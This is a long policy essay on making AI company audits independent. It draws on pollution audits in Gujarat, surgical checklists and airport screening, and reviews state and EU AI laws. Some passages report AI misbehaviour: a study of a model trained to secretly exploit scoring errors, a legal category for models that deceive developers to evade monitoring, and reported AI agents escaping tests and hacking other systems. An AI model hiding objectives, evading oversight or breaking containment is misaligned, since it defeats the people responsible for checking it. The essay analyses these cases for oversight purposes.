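Anthropic's archive lets outsiders check its promises, but an outsider who depends on a company for access or money may hesitate to publish bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test the effect of ending that dependence. Their study, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, is the strongest experiment on how to keep a review honest.

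### Auditors whom the factories could not choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The plant used to choose and pay the auditor. On paper, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

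The audits did little good. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of airborne dust readings were above the legal limit, while independent engineers who measured at the same plants soon afterwards found 59%.

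The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The old system continued at 240 of them, while the other 233, chosen at random, got a new one with four parts.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
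- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

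Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, gives this as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest audits changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time.

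The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no comparison group without it. The parts also depend on each other. Paying auditors from the pool would not by itself stop a plant from choosing a lenient one, and random assignment would not stop it from bribing one if nobody repeated the readings.

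The reform dealt with formality but not with disuse. Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. The system cost about $1,300 per plant, compared with benefits that Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated at $7,300.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted a statewide system in which software randomly assigns auditors to plants, so that neither officials nor auditors make the choice. Its guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. India's 2025 national audit rules provide for random assignment too, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

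Two years is too short to show whether the improvement lasts. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the readings could start colluding with the auditors. Someone could also cut the repeat visits to save money. The audits would still look independent, but the auditors would have lost their main reason to measure anything.

### What it would take to audit AI companies this way

AI companies mostly choose their own outside assessors and negotiate the terms with them. To change that, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Its founding principle is that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The think tank works on how to make auditing "effective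 and universal", Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI*. It has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who, in Brundage's words, "know where the bodies are buried", The Decoder reports.

The main proposal for outside checks, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which roughly matched the best practice of the time, auditors mostly examine one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and look at the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. The top level would rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 went well beyond testing a single model.

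Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work or fear losing access. They list several other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator, but recommend only that researchers study them urgently. A pool like Gujarat's seems the obvious one to try, since it has the best evidence behind it.

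It would be especially useful because auditors would have so few clients. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Even an auditor that worked for all six and nobody else, for equal fees, would get 17% of its income from each.

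Finding enough auditors would be harder than in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety testing of the most advanced AI. An expert on biological weapons can't do the work of an expert on hacking, so a random draw would have to choose among small groups of specialists. Assignments should probably last several years, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

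Repeating the readings is also harder with AI models. Two engineers who measure dust in the same chimney should get similar results, but two teams testing the same model may honestly disagree about what it can do. The team repeating the tests could start with claims that have a definite answer, such as whether a test ran on the final version of the model. Suppose a system card makes 40 such claims and four are false. Checking eight at random gives a 61% chance of finding at least one false claim. If ten are false, the chance is 92%. Checking a fifth of the claims is therefore enough to discourage widespread false reporting, but it could easily miss an isolated error.

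An AI audit can become a formality if the company sets the questions. For instance, it could ask an auditor to check whether a safety committee met, but not whether it ever delayed a release. In the AVERI paper, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry, and to draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses access without a good reason. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for auditors of company accounts after the Enron scandal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors. Both sources have an interest in the answer, since Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and several contributors to the AVERI paper work for organisations that test AI models.

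### Sending a weak assessment back

The engineers in Gujarat found false readings after auditors had filed them. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) can catch a poor impact assessment earlier, while the department still has time to improve it. According to an RPC post about its own value, more than 30% of assessments fail when departments first submit them, but fewer than 5% are still deficient at the end. The RPC's *Lack of government action could be leaving ineffective or out-of-date regulation* (2024) reports an earlier count consistent with these figures, in which 29 of the 35 assessments that initially failed eventually passed.

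This could mean that departments do better analysis or that they learn what the committee wants to read. Some evidence suggests that the analysis does improve. First drafts on trade agreements often played up the opportunities and gave too little attention to costs and risks. The Regulatory Policy Committee says it got departments to present both, so readers of the final versions learn more about the costs and risks.

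Departments' first drafts fail more often than they once did, though they should have improved if departments were learning to do better analysis. Perhaps staff leave and take the lessons with them, or departments submit rough work and rely on the committee to list its faults. The committee also advises on the repairs and then grades the result, so it is partly grading its own advice.

A fairer test would check whether the forecasts in returned assessments proved as accurate as those in assessments that passed at once. If they did, the repairs probably improved more than the presentation. Departments would need to finish far more of their five-year reviews before anyone could try this.

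The committee's influence has limits. Sending back a draft doesn't change the mind of a minister who has already decided. Ratings also vary between departments that face the same committee. In figures it published in 2024, 90% of ratings for the business department of the time were good or satisfactory, compared with 47% for the health department. Much of the difference must depend on a department's own analysts, or on how hard its subjects are.

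An AI company could copy the useful part by giving an outside reviewer its draft risk report before a release, early enough for the reviewer to send it back for changes. METR's criticism of Anthropic's 16-person survey, by contrast, concerned a model the public was already using. The company would publish both the first verdict and the final one, so that readers could see what had changed. This would take a few weeks and cause the company some embarrassment. Someone who hadn't seen the first round of comments could judge the final draft, to discourage the company from merely learning the reviewer's preferences.

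### Getting surgical teams to use the checklist again

A surgical checklist has to work in every operation, and when its use declines, the usual remedy is more training. Gillespie and Marshall (2015), in *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery*, reviewed 35 studies and found that 16 used teaching sessions, but most of these did not report how many sessions there were or what they covered. Fifteen of the 35 had little or no plan for introducing the checklist. Studies that looked at whether use lasted followed staff for one to 12 months. In the Tunisian hospital, use peaked after eight months, so a six-month study there would have missed the later decline.

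Gillespie and Marshall concluded that checklists last longer when doctors lead the effort and staff adapt the list to their own work. That fits the Ontario case, where nurses were responsible for a record that surgeons controlled. But the studies behind this conclusion were of very mixed quality, and some of the evidence was the researchers' own opinion of what had helped.

The largest test of a renewal programme took place in South Carolina, where a voluntary statewide programme helped hospitals adapt the checklist, train their teams and monitor how they used it. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme with 44 others.

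| | Deaths within 30 days, 2010 | Deaths within 30 days, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hospitals that completed the programme | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| 44 other hospitals | 3.50% | 3.71% |

These figures allow for differences in how ill the patients were. Haynes and colleagues put the difference between the two groups at 22%. Death rates fell by 16% in the 14 hospitals, and the rest of the difference comes from a small rise in the other hospitals, which could be chance. The comparison is more convincing because death rates in the two groups had moved in parallel before the programme began.

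Hospitals chose to join the programme and then had to complete it, which weakens the evidence. A hospital with stable management and cooperative surgeons is more likely to finish such a programme, and also more likely to be improving in other ways. The result is still much more encouraging than Ontario's, where hospitals had to report checklist use but got no comparable support. It suggests that the work of putting a checklist into practice matters more than the checklist itself.

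Gillespie and colleagues (2018) studied a shorter, four-week programme to improve checklist use at an Australian hospital, with observers in the operating rooms before and afterwards. Teams used all parts of the checklist more, including the neglected sign-out. Puzzlingly, though, reported incidents rose from 22 in 16,264 operations in the year before to 42 in 16,755 in the year after. More than half of the later incidents involved badly labelled specimens, which teams are supposed to check for during the sign-out.

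Perhaps staff had started to notice and report mistakes that they used to miss, but the study had no comparison hospital, so it can't rule out that more mistakes happened. Anyone who judges a revived review by the number of problems it reports will face the same difficulty.

The evidence that video feedback changes behaviour is better. Overdyk and colleagues (2016) put cameras in 23 operating rooms at an American hospital, and remote auditors passed each pause if the team used the checklist, paid attention, took long enough and did things in the right order. Some rooms, chosen at random, then began to get their results on screens and by text message, and later every room did.

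| Pause | Before feedback | Rooms with feedback | Rooms without feedback | After all rooms got feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 64% | 40% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 84% | 77% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 68% | 51% | 84% |

The rooms without feedback also improved greatly, especially at time-out. Staff probably moved between rooms and brought their new habits, or had learned what the auditors were looking for. Either way, the randomized comparison understates the effect of feedback or makes it unclear, and the final column has no comparison group. The study doesn't show whether teams kept this up for years or whether patients did better.

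Cameras and remote auditors cost money, although staff also got the rooms with feedback ready for the next patient 14% faster. Staff may resent being filmed. They may also learn to stand still for the required time without paying attention, which a remote auditor would have trouble detecting.

A hospital in Auckland took a much cheaper approach, replacing the paper checklist form with a copy on the wall that everyone could read. The anaesthetist led sign-in, the surgeon led time-out and a nurse led sign-out. Ong and colleagues (2016) found that teams followed the checklist better and participated more fully after the change. However, the study was a before-and-after comparison, and staff knew that the new version was under study.

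Auckland's design assigns responsibility for every pause, which the Ethiopian hospital had failed to do for sign-out. It also removes tick boxes, which nurses in Ontario had filled in early. But without a form there is no record of whether a check took place, so managers have to watch in person from time to time. If they stop, use could fall unnoticed.

AI companies could divide leadership of their reviews in the same way. The head of security, for example, would lead the check on whether outsiders could steal the model, and would have to delay the release if the answer was unsatisfactory. Companies could also record their release meetings and let an auditor watch a random sample. For checks due after a release, companies need to hold back some later step until the check is done, as surgeons hold off the first cut until the time-out is complete. A company might refuse to offer a model to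 more customers until staff have finished the first month's review.

### Planting problems for reviewers to find

Airports use software to counter the boredom of searching for something that is almost never there. It adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who stop the bag get a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let it through get a message that they missed it. Screeners therefore see "threats" regularly and get quick feedback, and their managers learn how many they catch.

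The same method could work for a committee that reads safety documents. Suppose it reads 200 a year and one contains a serious flaw. Adding 20 documents with planted flaws would raise the share with a flaw from 0.5% to 9.5%, for 10% more reading. It would also give the committee a rough estimate of its detection rate, which most safety committees don't have. If the committee finds 14 of the 20, its detection rate is about 70%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

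Planted cases keep reviewers alert and show when reviewers have stopped looking. They also add work and cause more false alarms. Somebody may mistake a real danger for a test, so an independent person has to keep a list of the planted cases and reveal each one promptly.

Planted problems become less useful if reviewers learn to recognise them, and they can also test too little of the review. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports had used artificial X-ray images for years. In one attempt an alarm went off, but the pat-down missed a fake bomb taped to the investigator's back. Practising on images doesn't improve pat-downs, so the planted problem has to go through the whole review, like the invented surgical device that American investigators sent to three ethics boards.

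In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its internal files or training data, did not. The success rate is weak evidence about aims that arise by accident, because the study used a single model, built by people who knew that a fair test needed a findable answer. The result does suggest that an auditor without inside access is at a serious disadvantage.

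Before a release, a company could regularly slip a model with a known hidden ability into its tests to see whether the testers notice. It could also plant suspicious sessions among the AI agent sessions that staff review. An outsider should choose the plants, because a company that chooses its own can pick ones that are easy to catch.

Auditors can also check whether a company has trained its model on their secret test questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding "canary data" to the questions, meaning distinctive text that appears nowhere else. If a later model can reproduce that text, the company has probably trained it on the test, and good scores no longer mean much. This takes almost no effort, but it only catches careless copying, because a company that wanted to cheat could remove the distinctive text first.

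### Removing steps that do nothing

All of these remedies add work, and too much work is one reason people avoid reviews. In *Safety clutter*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) looked at the opposite remedy, removing work. They define clutter as procedures, documents and roles that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work itself safer, and they describe three ways it builds up.

- Duplication is when workers do the same thing twice, for example by listing the same hazards on two forms for two managers.
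- Generalisation is when a rule made for one dangerous job spreads to jobs without the danger.
- Over-specification is when a rule lays down every detail of something that competent people could do in several safe ways.

Adding a form after an accident makes a manager appear to have acted, but deleting one exposes the manager to blame if an accident follows, even an unrelated one. Somebody senior therefore has to accept responsibility for each deletion. Rae and Provan's work explains well why useless steps survive, but it is not an experiment and doesn't show that removing those steps makes sites safer.

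Asking workers which steps are useless is a sensible start, because they know which forms nobody reads. Their experience is a poorer guide to steps that catch rare dangers. If a check catches a serious problem once in 500 uses, a team that does it 200 times a year has a 67% chance of going the whole year without catching anything. Before deleting such a check, a manager could plant a few problems and see whether another check finds them all. If one does, the first check is a duplicate.

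Pruning turns into a formality when it has a quota, just as a review does when it is judged by the number of completed forms. A British department, for instance, could help meet the government's 25% target for cutting administrative burdens by dropping whatever was easiest to drop.

AI companies have a lot to prune. They could start by replacing saturated tests, on which models already score near the maximum, with harder ones. For each test, a company could write down which result would change its decision about a release. If no result would, the test belongs in a research paper rather than the release review. Companies should list the tests they drop and name the replacements, so that readers of a shorter system card can tell whether the company chose its tests better or just tested less.

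### Approvals that expire

A rule can make a review's result expire, so that nobody has to notice the review is out of date. An expiry date is meant for reviews that people do once and never repeat. It works only if the people who must renew the approval are the ones who suffer when it lapses.

The American security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind it expire. Federal inspectors could no longer enforce the plants' security plans. The lapse put no burden on the plants, and any extra danger it created fell on workers and neighbours, who had no say in Congress's timetable.

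Deadlines without consequences are also weak, though they do no direct harm. Britain's business department promised to complete its nine overdue reviews by July 2025 but still had four overdue in December, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Post implementation reviews update on progress across government* (2025).

An expiring certificate works better because a company that wants to keep it has to arrange the next review. Brundage and colleagues propose that every AI audit state the conditions under which its conclusion holds, such as the model version and safety settings, and that the conclusion lapse when one of these changes significantly. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's management, once or twice a year, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes from day to day.

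Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to cancel a certificate. If every small update did, auditors would be swamped and would start renewing certificates without checking, and the remedy would become a formality. If only large changes counted, a company could make many small ones without triggering a new audit. A practical compromise would be to compare each version with the last one that auditors fully examined, rather than with the version just before it, so that small changes add up.

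Customers and insurers could help enforce the expiry date before any government does. A bank that uses an AI model to handle payments could require a current audit in its contract and refuse new versions if the audit lapsed. The AI company would lose money from the delay, so it would have a reason to book the auditors early. It would also have a reason to look for quick and friendly ones, so the bank would do well to choose the auditor itself.

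## What the law now requires of AI developers, and whether it binds

A bank can require an audit in its contract with an AI company, but most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no contract with its developer, so they depend on the law. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly outside audits in 2028. The European Union has its own rules and much larger fines.

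### The three state laws

The state laws apply in full only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. To count, the model must contribute by giving expert help with certain weapons, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or by evading control.

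California's SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and risks from the company's own use of its models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release of a new frontier model. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

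These duties address some familiar problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, and a large developer that released a new frontier model without one today would break the law. Zhu found that companies' change logs often left out loosened commitments, and companies must now give reasons for such changes. But they decide which changes are material enough to need explaining, and the law sets no standard for judging their reasons.

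Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 made it close to a copy of California's law. The final text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds an office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that can write rules and charges developers for its costs.

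Illinois goes furthest. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it complies with the law, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

### Europe's rules and the White House accord

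The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's law mostly lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a European regulator has more to check a framework against.

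Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the term President Trump prefers for AI of any kind. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans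 a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and, as Stan reports, set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Outsiders can easily see whether a company meets a deadline, but a company that misses one breaks no law.

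| Rules | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report risk assessments by the release | The Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
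| Illinois SB 315, mostly from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An auditor the company hires, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million, in the bill as it left the Senate |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and limit systemic risks | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on market access |
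| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Company boards and the auditors they hire | None |

The American part of this table could change soon. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. But in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and The Midas Project notes that it proposed no federal requirement for frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed that recommendation and the accord stayed voluntary, the state duties would disappear and nothing binding would replace them.

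### Near misses that nobody has to report

All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition leaves out most near misses. Theft of a model's weights or a company's loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 53 introduced this condition by narrowing some categories to "those that actually result in harm".

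Companies must report one category of incident even if it causes no harm. This category covers a model that deceives the company to get around the company's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another organisation's computers, the company probably wouldn't have to report the incident to California unless the agent also deceived the company, hurt somebody or did enormous damage. Under a similar definition, NASA would not have had to report the 707 marks on the space shuttle Atlantis.

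From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary may well be short because the law defines incidents narrowly, and legislators could mistake its shortness for evidence of a good safety record.

### Why a legal duty can make a framework thinner

Legislators had reasons to build on the companies' own frameworks. The developers understood their systems best, and The Midas Project says a bill had little chance of passing unless it worked with the industry's existing approach. But a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it.

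Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release any model that lies more than half the time on a named test, while another promises to consider honesty "as appropriate". If both release a model that exceeds that limit, only the first has clearly broken its framework, and therefore the law.

Many frameworks already resemble the second company's. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. It is also legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

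Anthropic has separated its legal duties from its main safety policy. It had endorsed SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy already covered much of what the law requires, but it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law just before it took effect. The Midas Project calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The group expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, since it believes the company designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

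Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company keeps separate documents. Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on its central measures against the worst risks, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, whereas SB 53's definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries.

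That is a good reason to have a second document, especially as more governments add their own requirements, but it doesn't explain why the second document should contain weaker commitments on dangers that both cover. Anthropic could have copied its firmest commitments, such as the ASL-3 protections, into the compliance framework. But it would have risked a fine for breaking them and gained no legal benefit, so any company's lawyers would probably advise against it.

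SB 53 may partly cover the voluntary policy. It forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they appear in the compliance framework. The Attorney General might be able to act if Anthropic's voluntary policy described safeguards that the company didn't have. A broken promise would be harder to punish, because the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and the company may have meant to keep the promise.

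New York may be better placed than California to stop companies' frameworks from becoming less detailed. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* nevertheless treats the two states' required frameworks as identical. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to decide that a framework without measurable thresholds isn't detailed enough. A company might challenge such a rule in court, and it isn't yet clear who would win.

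The Illinois audit requires the auditor to check compliance and to assess the company's internal controls, including how it empowers the senior staff responsible for them. The compliance check will do little about a thin framework, but the assessment of controls could reveal that managers ignore a risk officer, even at a company that has kept every written promise.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, which is the weakness that the experiment in Gujarat removed, though the company can't make the fee depend on the result. The company may also make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Even the Attorney General receives the report with the company's redactions.

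### A fine worth 13 minutes of sales

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). That is about $75,000 a minute, so California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue, and New York's maximum of $3 million equals about 40 minutes.

OpenAI's sales come to about $109 million a day. If it delayed a model by one day to finish a review and lost 1% of that day's sales, the delay would cost $1.09 million, more than California's maximum fine for a single violation. So even if the company were certain that the state would fine it, the fine alone would give it no financial reason to wait.

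California's legislature cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, and New York cut its two limits from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster notes. California's original maximum would have equalled a little over two hours of OpenAI's sales. Fines apply to each violation, so they can add up, but it would take 109 fines of $1 million to equal one day of those sales.

The European limit on fines rises with a company's sales. A fine at the 3% limit equals about 11 days of sales, which at OpenAI's recent pace would be $1.2 billion. With even a 10% chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be $120 million, or slightly more than a day's sales. That could be enough to make a short delay worthwhile, though the Commission may rarely impose the maximum.

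### What a company could lose besides money

A lawsuit by an attorney general could harm a company more than the fine itself. The company might have to hand over internal messages and test results, and a judgment against it would publicly establish that it had broken its own safety rules. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

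In Britain, publicity helped with overdue reviews but not with late impact assessments. Disclosure laws may similarly do more to get documents published on time than to hold back a finished model.

If a California company punishes a protected employee for reporting a breach, the employee can also ask a judge to order the company to stop. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This protection could matter more than the fine, because outsiders seldom see a breach. At Boeing, for example, a worker brought the false test records to light.

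SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The legislature removed contractors from the bill. An engineer on another team who noticed a false test record would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which mainly lists owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, which OpenAI earns in less than a second, plus any fees the company owes.

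The European Commission's power to restrict a model is much more serious, since a company could lose sales across the Union. The clearest US example of such a restriction came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department had Anthropic's Fable suspended, though not under these laws.

### Complaints and investigations so far

Outside groups have done much of the visible enforcement work. The Midas Project has accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking their frameworks. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the law doesn't apply to that release. The complaints against OpenAI and Google are about GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Deep Think, which were released in February 2026, after it took effect.

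The OpenAI dispute depends on an unclear clause in the company's own framework. In the Google case, the question is timing. SB 53 requires a company to publish its risk assessments by the time it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Google released an updated Deep Think and published the model card for its underlying model a week later. If the update was a substantial modification, the card was late. But under SB 53 each company explains in its framework how it determines whether a modification is substantial, so Google's own definition could decide the case.

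The Midas Project can't take these complaints to court under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The New York and Illinois laws don't give private groups a right to sue either. American environmental groups, by contrast, could challenge an agency that avoided a full environmental impact statement, though courts have recently become more deferential to agencies. The AI laws could go unused if a state attorney general has other priorities or too few staff.

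Europe may provide the first major test of whether the law binds. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

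The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover such tests. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the companies could reply that they meant to run closed tests and that the containment failed. The Commission could answer that a test is no longer closed once an agent is inside somebody else's computers.

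If the companies win this argument, European regulators will have less say over a model in the months before its release, when its developer is still finding out what it can do. The state laws cover this period a little better. Large developers have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the state office has to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether they contain anything useful.

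### Flexible laws or fixed minimum standards

The policy analyst Dean Ball has said that SB 53's lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The record of AI testing supports him. If a law had made Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability compulsory in 2025, companies would soon have had to keep running tests that were mostly saturated.

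SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it won't cover equally dangerous models if developers learn to train them with fewer. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can't change the law.

A fixed limit can also encourage companies to aim just below it. The Midas Project reports that Grok Code Fast 1 far exceeded xAI's 50% limit on lying, and that the company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. The score alone can't show whether the newer model really was more honest or xAI had worked on it only until it passed.

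The Midas Project agrees that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards, but it doesn't want the companies to write them either. It points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules under a federal regulator's oversight. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted, then license and oversee competing private bodies that would work out the technical methods. If developers could choose among these bodies, though, they might pick the most lenient, so it would be better for the government to assign a body to each developer.

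Common standards would also address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment, which was that its rules restrained only Anthropic. The company writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Such a system would still leave out developers in countries that didn't join.

Flexibility is much more valuable for the tests than for the procedure around them. Without guessing which tests will matter in 2028, a legislature could already require companies to decide what result would count as dangerous before they run a test, let an outsider read the raw results, and name a replacement for any safeguard they drop. A specialist body could then choose the tests and replace them when newer models make them obsolete.

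New York's office comes closest to such a body, since it has steady funding and the power to write rules. It will have to recruit from the few hundred people who specialise in testing the most advanced AI, and the companies it oversees can probably pay them more. It can recommend changes to the law in its first yearly report, due in 2028.
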